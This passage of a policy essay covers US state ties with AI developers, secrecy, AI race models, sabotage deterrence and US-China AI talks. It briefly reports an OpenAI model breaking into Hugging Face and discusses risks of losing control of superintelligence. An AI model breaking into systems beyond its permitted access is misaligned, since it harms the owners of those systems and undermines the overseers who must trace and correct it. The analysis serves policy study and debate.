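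*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House kept the framework unpublished and would not say who had seen it. In September a coalition from the left and the right asked for it to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers.

The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government responded quickly, but the 132 pages it released reveal very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). By mid-October the public still didn't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, two of the gaps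 listed in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

The White House's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the military, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI models. The threats listed include malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. The government may share threat intelligence, run joint attack exercises, and help to secure data centres and vet companies' staff.

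Most of these measures would make theft harder without hiding anything the public now sees, but staff vetting is an exception. A company that clears its researchers through the government may start to divide its work by clearance, as Groves did in the Manhattan Project, where most people knew only what their own task required. A safety researcher without clearance might then be unable to examine the model that most needs it. The memorandum does not require this, but its public text includes no safeguard against it. The memorandum also orders a classified annex that outsiders cannot assess.

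### Secrecy without the state

Developers also keep secrets for their own reasons. Between August and October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff reviewed internal performance data, computing budgets and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other developers' models.

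Readers cannot judge which end of that range is more likely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is both commercial and safety-related, since a method that helps a competitor catch up also speeds up the AI race. Outsiders cannot tell how much each concern counted, and a company has a strong incentive to mention the more respectable one.

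The agreement did leave METR some protection. METR could state whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It was also free to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) had published a review finding that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

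Access to the private evidence changed what the public learned. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it considered the estimate more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was true but gave readers the wrong impression. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research,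 based on what it expected from future models.

Company secrecy therefore does some of the same damage as state secrecy, and a developer that stayed away from government would still have things to hide. The remedies differ, though. Anthropic could let METR in and could publish the redacted evidence at any time, whereas a company holding classified information needs the government's permission, and an employee who leaks it can go to prison. But Protect Democracy could sue the government for its records under a law that gives the public no right to Anthropic's, while METR needed the company's agreement to get in.

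### What secrecy buys and what it costs

Model weights are the clearest case for secrecy, because a developer cannot undo a theft. Keeping weights secret also hinders outsiders relatively little, since they can test a model's behaviour by sending it requests. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need more access, but a company can supervise that access without handing over a copy.

Keeping a newly discovered weakness secret gives time to fix it, but only until someone else finds it. If five other laboratories each had a 3% chance a month of finding it, the secret would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving seven months and less than a 3% chance of surviving two years. These numbers are invented, and real discoveries tend to cluster as laboratories reach similar abilities. But Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, which suggests that a comparable laboratory's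 chance is not small. Their plan to replace most of their vulnerable systems in the first half of 2027 fits a secret that lasts months, but an organisation that needs several years cannot count on the secret lasting that long.

Even if a secret holds until encryption is upgraded, the upgrade will protect future messages but not encrypted data that adversaries have already copied. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting such data to unlock later.

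How much secrecy harms safety research depends on what developers hide. A better way to detect that a model is deceiving its users helps every developer that learns of it, including Chinese ones, and gives away little of military value. Attackers can use other safety findings, such as a reliable way to defeat a model's refusals, as instructions. Gross's results suggest that limited sharing among approved partners can preserve much of the benefit for those partners, but that the people left out are worse off. In AI, those people include many of the researchers with no commercial or military stake in the findings.

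Outside checks can still work under much secrecy if the checker sees the full evidence and can report what is missing. METR's arrangement with Anthropic met these conditions at a private company. A cleared expert could do the same for the NSA's tests if the clearance terms let them publish a conclusion and disagree with the agency. Without that right, the expert's review would reassure officials without informing the public.

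Secrecy is hardest to justify for the rules. Officials have good reasons to keep the hacking benchmarks secret, because publishing them would show attackers what to try and let developers train their models to the test. But an attacker would learn almost nothing from the scope of the framework, the length of a review or the conditions for sharing a model, while voters and legislators need this information to decide whether they approve of the arrangement. If the threshold were published, developers might build models that score just below it, but the large developers best placed to do that have already seen the framework.

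## Whether closer state ties help or hurt international coordination

Other governments cannot see inside a classified American program, so China has to decide how fast to push its own developers without knowing how far ahead the Americans are or what they would do with the lead. Closer ties between developers and the American state could help countries agree on limits, because a government can make promises for its companies and enforce them. But they could also convince a rival that it faces a weapons program. Researchers have used formal models and simulation games to study which effect matters more, and their results can be compared with some diplomatic history.

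### A race in which teams cut safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster.

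A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, so a team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but the runner-up limits how careful it can be. The winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose two American developers have capabilities of 0.90 and 0.80, a Chinese developer has 0.75, and the enmity is 0.5. The lead is 0.10, so the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. The leader cannot be more careful, for this reason:

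1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, its score would be 0.60.
2. The runner-up could beat that score with a safety level just under 0.2, and would then expect a payoff of almost 0.2.
3. If it let the leader win, it would expect only 0.15, which is 0.3 times the 0.5 it gets from a rival's success. So it cuts safety.
4. The leader has to cut its own safety until undercutting stops paying. At 0.2, the runner-up expects 0.1 whether it undercuts or not.

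If the US government merges the two American developers into one project that keeps the stronger one's capability, the runner-up becomes a Chinese developer, the lead grows to 0.15, and safety rises to 0.3. But the merger may also make the race more hostile, which would shrink or eliminate the gain in safety.

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
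| Three separate developers | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| American developers merged | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Merged, with more enmity | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Merged, with the most enmity possible | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 85% |
| Merged, but bureaucracy cuts capability to 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

The capabilities in this example are invented, but the same trade-off appears when the paper's formula averages over all possible capabilities. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 53% with three teams and 42% with two. Raising enmity to about 0.7 would cancel the benefit of having one fewer team.

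Only the runner-up's enmity matters here, because the leader wins however it feels about its rivals. The effect of a merger between American developers and the state therefore depends on how much worse China would find a victory by the US government than one by an American company. It could be much worse, because a company mostly wants customers. But Chinese officials may already see American developers as part of the American state because of their Pentagon contracts, in which case a formal takeover would change little.

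Merging the American companies would not help much if the Chinese developer were already more hostile to them than they are to each other. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity but mention that a refined model could vary it. If the Chinese developer's enmity towards the American companies were already 0.75, while their enmity towards each other was 0.5, the Chinese developer would hold the leader to a safety level of 0.2 even before the merger, so the merger would gain nothing.

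More information can make the race more dangerous. With three teams and an enmity of 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 33% if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. It is 63% if each team knows only its own, and 53% if everyone knows everything. Total ignorance is safest because no team knows that it is behind and needs to take risks to catch up. But developers today know a lot about their own models, so the realistic choice is between the last two cases. Which of those is safer depends on the enmity and on how much capability counts in the race. The model therefore gives no general reason to think that state secrecy would make a race safer.

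These results rest on strong assumptions:

- One team wins everything, and the runner-up's AI never matters. In practice OpenAI and Anthropic overtake each other every few months.
- Every unit of safety costs a unit of speed. OpenAI lost only two to six weeks by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.
- A disaster hurts all teams equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. A failure that mainly hurt the team responsible would encourage more caution.
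- No team hates its rivals so much that it would prefer a disaster to their victory.
- Teams choose their safety levels independently, with no regulator and no agreements.

The last assumption leaves out the main thing governments could contribute. Suppose the American and Chinese governments each held their developers to a safety level of 0.9. The merged American project would still win, but the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 10%. Even the losing side's expected payoff would rise, from 0.15 to 0.45. But each government would need to be confident that the other was not secretly cutting safety.

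### Whether restraint needs much trust

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the required confidence is lower than most people assume. They start from two premises that make a race look attractive. The first is that artificial superintelligence, a system vastly better than humans at almost every cognitive task, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments know this and care most about their own survival.

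They argue that these premises make racing dangerous for the state that tries it. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the data centres before the project finished. A system that could defeat the world's armies would also threaten its builders if they lost control of it, and the very fast progress needed to build it before rivals caught up would leave little time to learn how to control it. If the builders kept control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens.

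If the United States keeps its research secret but China steals it anyway, the American lead disappears. If China can't steal it, China has more reason to attack. The United States could avoid provoking China if the race were so close that China expected to win, but then neither side would have time to spare for safety.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table seems to list the column player's payoff first, since on the usual reading a state would hold back even against a rival that raced.)

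With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even weak verification would be enough. But that threshold depends heavily on how much a state would gain by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. Above 10, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

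Their paper also contains a less reassuring example. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. The United States considers a Chinese superintelligence no better than a loss of control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would also hold back. The example leaves out the risk of war and the danger to democracy, which would lower that threshold. Still, the gap between the thresholds in the two examples, one in nine and nine in ten, shows how much the argument depends on how bad leaders think it would be to lose to each other.

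Other models also reach different conclusions, for similar reasons. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the advantage of coming first is so large that players race no matter how severe the shared catastrophe would be. But Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

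Verification can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections good enough to catch cheating often do this. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that agreements work best for technologies whose military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart, and which are not spread throughout a country's armed forces and economy. Ordinary AI meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and nobody would yet depend on its product.

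The clearest way military contracts could make an international agreement harder is by complicating inspections. If the Pentagon runs intelligence analysis in the same data centres where a company trains its next model, a Chinese inspector could not check the training without getting close to the intelligence work. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping training and intelligence work separate. The leading developers also sell the same frontier models to businesses and militaries, which makes a separate superintelligence project harder to identify than it seemed in 2024.

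### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that governments will restrain each other without a treaty, because if one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang led Scale AI at the time, which sold data services to the Pentagon.

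The sabotage could escalate in steps. A government would start with espionage, then secretly corrupt training data or damage chips. If that failed, it could openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the data centre or threaten other targets. To keep this from causing a war, the proposal suggests agreeing in advance on what each step means, building data centres far from cities, and letting inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site complies, without revealing its secrets.

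Hendrycks and colleagues think deterrence would make a voluntary moratorium unnecessary. They also doubt that one would work, because armed forces want exactly the abilities that would trigger it, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

*Superintelligence Strategy* criticizes the idea of an American Manhattan Project for AI because satellites would easily spot the site, many of the best researchers are Chinese nationals, and China would respond rather than let the United States win. The paper treats AI as a matter of national security, yet it opposes the role that would tie developers most closely to the state. A company selling to the public gives a rival less reason to attack than a secret state project with the stated aim of military supremacy.

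The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on detection, because a dangerous jump in AI research may not be as obvious as a missile launch. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A foreign intelligence service without that access would have to guess, and could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

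### What players do in simulation games

Games let people react to each other in ways that equations leave out. The best-known game on this subject is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which teams play governments and leading AI companies. Over several rounds they invest in research, negotiate, spy on each other and respond to crises, while a facilitator decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years.

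Races in the games were destabilising, and the interests of companies and governments were hard to align. Players often reached international agreements, but these frequently came under strain. Katzke and Futerman report that states losing the race regularly went to war with the leader. The losing players tended to feel justified because no treaty protected their country's independence once the leader deployed its AI.

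This supports the worry about provoking rivals, and it also suggests that a guarantee to the losing side may matter as much as a limit on the winning side. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because it consists of facilitators' impressions, the designers decided in advance how powerful AI would become, and players can start a war in a game much more easily than leaders can in office.

### The Baruch Plan and the Pugwash meetings

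Governments have tried once before to put a revolutionary technology under international control from the start. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by Truman, presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and would inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

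The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any controls. Each side's proposal put the risk on the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own program while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed without knowing whether Stalin was building a bomb, as he in fact was. The UN's atomic commission approved the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

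The American government owned its entire atomic program and could have bound every laboratory in the country, but state control was not enough to produce an agreement. It probably made the American offer less believable, because the offer came from an armed state that had just used the weapon. But it seems unlikely that private ownership would have done better in 1946, with Stalin determined to have a bomb. The clearest lesson is that the leader's offer needs to protect the side that is behind during the transition, a problem that also appeared in the games.

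Scientists then tried informal contact. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto warning of nuclear war. It led to a conference that Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left Los Alamos when Germany gave up its bomb project, helped to organise. In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War and from China met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The meetings continued for decades, and Rotblat and the Pugwash organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

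The participants could not promise anything for their governments, but they could test ideas that diplomats were not ready to propose. Historians credit the meetings with helping to prepare the 1963 test ban and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a precedent for limits on protecting data centres. It is hard to say how much the meetings mattered, since both governments had their own reasons to sign. The meetings' influence depended on access to officials. Soviet scientists attended with their government's permission and reported back to it, and several Americans advised presidents.

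Private scientists later carried out some actual verification. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic monitoring equipment near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The Reagan administration opposed a complete test ban and had no such arrangement. By accepting the monitors on its soil, the Soviet Union made it harder to argue that verification was impossible.

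### The Paris Call and the companies that signed it

AI companies have begun to make international commitments without their governments. On 9 November 2026 ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

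The Paris Call shows that OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to sign a safety text that their own government had not. It is much weaker evidence that such texts change behaviour, because a company can decide for itself when testing is appropriate. Google's missing signature also matters, because OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Google and would be at a disadvantage if they made a burdensome promise that it had not. They may have been able to sign because the promises required little of them.

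In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Zhipu AI of Beijing, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Eight months later, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its trade blacklist for helping to modernise the Chinese military. The commitments remained in place, but American companies now had good reason to avoid close technical cooperation with the only Chinese company that had signed them.

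### How Chinese developers stand to their state

Most leading Chinese developers are private companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Alibaba is listed on stock exchanges, and Moonshot has venture capital backing. Their ownership resembles that of their American competitors, but they have far less freedom to refuse the state's demands. A 2017 law obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Since August 2023, companies have in practice had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Unlike American pre-release testing, which is voluntary and concentrates on hacking and weapons, the Chinese review is compulsory, and much of it concerns politically forbidden content.

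Anthropic publicly refused the US military's terms, sued the defence department and won in California. A Chinese company could hardly have done the same. Any agreement between an American and a Chinese company would need at least the tolerance of the Chinese government, so the American company would in effect be negotiating with the Chinese state. If Beijing did agree to a limit, though, it could probably enforce it on its large developers faster than Washington could on American ones.

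An agreement would be harder to enforce on models whose weights are already public, such as DeepSeek's. It would therefore have to cover models before release, when both governments already have some access to them.

American chip policy affects the race too. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these chips entirely. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the rule leaves more room for safety by widening the American lead, but probably also reduces that room by raising Chinese enmity. Nobody has measured either effect well enough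 to say which is larger.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments began official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after their presidents reached an agreement in San Francisco the previous November, according to Fudan University. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the American side treated the talks as specialised work on security risks, led by the National Security Council and the State Department. China saw them more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as it had the climate talks.

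The talks resumed under Trump in 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in May that the two presidents had agreed during Trump's visit to China to start a new dialogue. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the governments formally established it and agreed to create a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says their militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

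In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also include sharing methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chinese state media described Xi's position more generally, reporting that he asked for more coordination to keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes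 that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

The Shenzhen agreement is close in subject to one of Anthropic's two restrictions, its limit on autonomous killing. The Pentagon punished Anthropic in February for insisting on that limit, and nine months later the president accepted a related one in talks with China. Anthropic's limit would have covered a single drone choosing a single target, while Bessent spoke of major operations. But Anthropic could bind only one supplier in one country, and the Pentagon replaced the company. An agreement between presidents could cover every supplier in both countries, if compliance could be verified.

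Compliance with the agreement would be very difficult to check. A human who approves 200 targets an hour and one who spends a day on each are both involved, and outside observers could not tell them apart. The agreement is better understood as a shared principle that later talks could make specific.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a racing state as one that avoids slowing its own developers and tries to slow its rivals', and American policy still fits that description. Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent defended the chip restrictions and called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chinese commentators are suspicious too. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media attributed the American request for talks to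 fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. A commentary from Tsinghua University warns that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments act in line with their stated aims.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What states can do and what companies can do

People who think closer state ties help coordination can point out that only governments can bind a whole industry, punish cheating and let foreign inspectors in. The worked example supports this, since the largest gain in safety came from a minimum that both governments enforced. Even OpenAI and Anthropic together could not have given China a credible promise in 2026, because Google and Meta could have ignored it.

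The opposing argument is that governments have the power to make promises and usually don't use it. The Baruch Plan failed even though the US government controlled every American nuclear laboratory, while scientists and private groups kept discussions going and sometimes showed that a limit was workable. If a state absorbs its AI developers, it gains the power to make promises but loses people who could talk to the other side without representing their country.

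The two arguments concern different kinds of tie. To negotiate well, a government needs information from its developers. It gets this through testing and incident reports, not by owning the companies or running their models on classified networks. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's own researchers had to trace what had happened, so an American official could use the US-China incident channel to warn Beijing about a similar incident only if a developer had reported it. Reporting ties therefore help coordination and do little to make a company look like a weapons laboratory.

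Closer state ties give the government control over who receives which information. Britain learned the details of the December cryptographic weaknesses through a US briefing, and China is unlikely to have received the same briefing. Companies that want an incident warning to reach every country may also need a direct route, such as the alerts in the Paris Call.

A company that accepts the buyer's terms and allows any lawful use cannot also promise foreign developers that it will keep its models out of autonomous weapons, unless American law already forbids them. If it made that promise anyway and kept it, the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law might let the Pentagon designate it a supply-chain risk. The Paris Call mostly avoids this conflict because it concerns testing and alerts, but a future agreement among companies to restrict military uses would not. Such restrictions now depend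 on governments agreeing to them, so the vague promise from Shenzhen matters more than it would if companies could still set their own limits.

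## Arguments over who should have the last word

Officials, executives, engineers and critics have given at least seven answers to the question of whether a company should be able to set its own limits on military use, and each answer puts someone different in charge. The answers depend partly on principle and partly on claims about how reliable models are, how many suppliers exist and how governments behave. Some of those claims are easier to check than others.

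### Elected governments

Hegseth's case starts from the fact that officials answer to voters for a war and companies don't. His AI strategy of January 2026, published by the Department of War (2026), calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Together with what he and his officials said during the dispute with Anthropic, the argument runs as follows:

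1. Decisions about the use of force belong to officials whom voters can hold to account.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use makes part of such a decision itself.
3. In combat there may be no time to ask the supplier for an exception.
4. The armed forces should therefore buy only models that come without limits on lawful use.

In an interview transcribed in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026), Emil Michael said that Boeing does not tell the Pentagon where it can fly a plane. He also said that when he asked Anthropic about a hypersonic missile that leaves two minutes to respond, the company's people told him to call them. Anthropic denies this. CDR Salamander, a blogger who planned operations in Kabul, was reminded of the conditions that allied governments attached to their troops in Afghanistan. A district might hold 2,500 allied soldiers, of whom only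 100 could go on combat missions.

That comparison helps Anthropic more than it seems to. The coalition accepted restricted troops because they were better than none, and its planners knew the restrictions in advance. A contract that names two forbidden uses can work the same way. The phone call is the dangerous part of Michael's story, and it is a reason to set clear limits rather than to have none.

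A supplier's refusal takes a decision away from the government only if the government cannot buy elsewhere. Michael said the Pentagon depended on one vendor in February. The worry about losing control of such decisions was therefore reasonable then, but much less so by September, when most of the classified work had moved. Lawfare argued that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". The D.C. Circuit majority treated weighing the risks of a new technology as the secretary's responsibility, but it was ruling on which companies he may exclude and did not hold that a company must sell on his terms.

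Elected officials also disagreed with each other. Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, accused the department of trying to bully a leading company in a statement from his office, *Warner Raises Alarm Over Defense Dept Pressure on Anthropic* (2026). Senator Markey's office called the threats an abuse of government power in a 2026 letter. Former secretaries of the armed services and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion.

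The principle is most convincing when it gives the last word to Congress. Hegseth's strategy moves some of that authority away from Congress by creating a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI's contractual limit on those weapons depends partly on Pentagon policy, so officials might be able to loosen it without asking Congress or OpenAI.

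### The company that made the model

Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose its own contractors. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives a separate argument for each of Anthropic's restrictions.

He argues that Anthropic should not yet supply Claude to select and attack targets without a human, because today's frontier models are not reliable enough and a company should not knowingly supply a product that endangers soldiers and civilians. He adds that fully autonomous weapons would need oversight and guardrails that do not exist today. He writes that these weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, but the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability.

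Michael's aircraft analogy is a good reply to this. Boeing knows better than the Air Force how much strain a wing can take and puts the limit in the flight manual, but a pilot may still exceed it in an emergency. Similarly, Anthropic's knowledge of Claude gives it a duty to warn, as the Supreme Court required of contractors in *Boyle*. The analogy is imperfect because engineers can measure how a wing fails, but nobody can write an equally precise manual for a language model. Still, knowing a product well doesn't give its maker authority over the people who use it, though it does give the maker a good reason not to sell, just as a surgeon may refuse an operation she thinks is too dangerous even if the patient accepts the risk.

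He makes a different argument against mass domestic surveillance, which he says a developer should exclude even where it is legal. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He says that lawmakers have not caught up with this and that such surveillance is incompatible with democratic values.

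Expertise helps only with the claim about what AI can do. Amodei knows more than most people about Claude, but that doesn't make him an authority on what democracy requires. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government.

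However, Thayer also says that a company may decline the government's business. He and Amodei therefore disagree on a narrow question, whether a company that does sell to the government may set conditions. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that such conditions are ordinary in defence contracts.

The number of companies that impose a condition also matters. When Anthropic alone refuses a lawful use, the Pentagon loses a supplier but can still do what it wants. If every frontier developer refused the same use, they would in effect change the law for an army that needs their models, without a vote. Some people would welcome such a ban on mass surveillance but might not trust the same few companies to decide the next issue.

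### Individual employees

Employees who refuse military work argue that people are responsible for harm they knowingly help to cause, and that an employment contract doesn't transfer that responsibility to the employer, so an employee may refuse. Joseph Rotblat acted on this argument when he left Los Alamos. Few people reject it outright, but they mostly disagree about how much it justifies.

American law exempts conscripts from fighting only if they object to war in any form, not just to a particular war. An engineer who objects only to autonomous killing would fail that test. But unlike a conscript, the engineer can resign, and so needs less protection.

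DeepMind's union organisers want staff to have the right to refuse particular projects. That right would protect someone whose manager asked them to connect Gemini to a targeting system. It would do little for a colleague who improves Gemini's general reasoning, because the military gets that improvement too. To avoid contributing, the colleague would have to leave, or the company would have to drop the customer. If the company dropped the customer because 5% of the staff objected, it would impose their moral views on the other 95%, some of whom may think it wrong to send soldiers into battle with worse tools.

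Conscience can also lead people who share the same fear to opposite decisions. Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) praises Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic because he thought that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. It condemns Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic who stays even though he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger works on making models safer, so staying is defensible if that work lowers the risk by more than it raises it by helping Anthropic build the next model, though nobody can measure either effect well.

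### Companies in the state's debt

In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alexander Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue that engineers have a duty to help defend the country instead of spending their talent on advertising and photo-sharing apps. They say public money and military projects built the American technology industry, which still depends on the security the state provides. They also say future wars will depend on software, and that rival states will not hold back while Americans debate the ethics.

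Karp and Zamiska separate the decision to fight from the duty to equip those who fight. They write that if a Marine asks for a better rifle, the country should build it, and that the same applies to software. In their view, citizens can still argue about whether the war is right.

The historical premise is mostly sound, since the OSRD paid for much of the early work on radar. But companies can meet an obligation to the public in several ways, including taxes, and even in 1940 firms that took government money refused patent terms they disliked. The rifle example also leaves out Amodei's concern, because a Marine cannot use a rifle to read the web histories of a whole city. A person might owe it to the country both to build good weapons for its soldiers and to refuse to build something that officials could use against its citizens.

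Palantir depends heavily on government customers, so Karp has an interest in the conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong.

Anthropic is the hardest case for Karp and Zamiska because it largely did what they ask. It put its models on classified networks before any other frontier developer. By Amodei's account, it also gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude. It still ended up in court against the Pentagon, so accepting a duty to help doesn't settle who decides what the help is for.

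### One project led by the state

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would start its own project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He mostly presented this as a forecast, but he also argued for it:

1. AI that surpasses humans may arrive within a few years and would give its owner a decisive military advantage.
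2. Private laboratories cannot protect it from Chinese spies.
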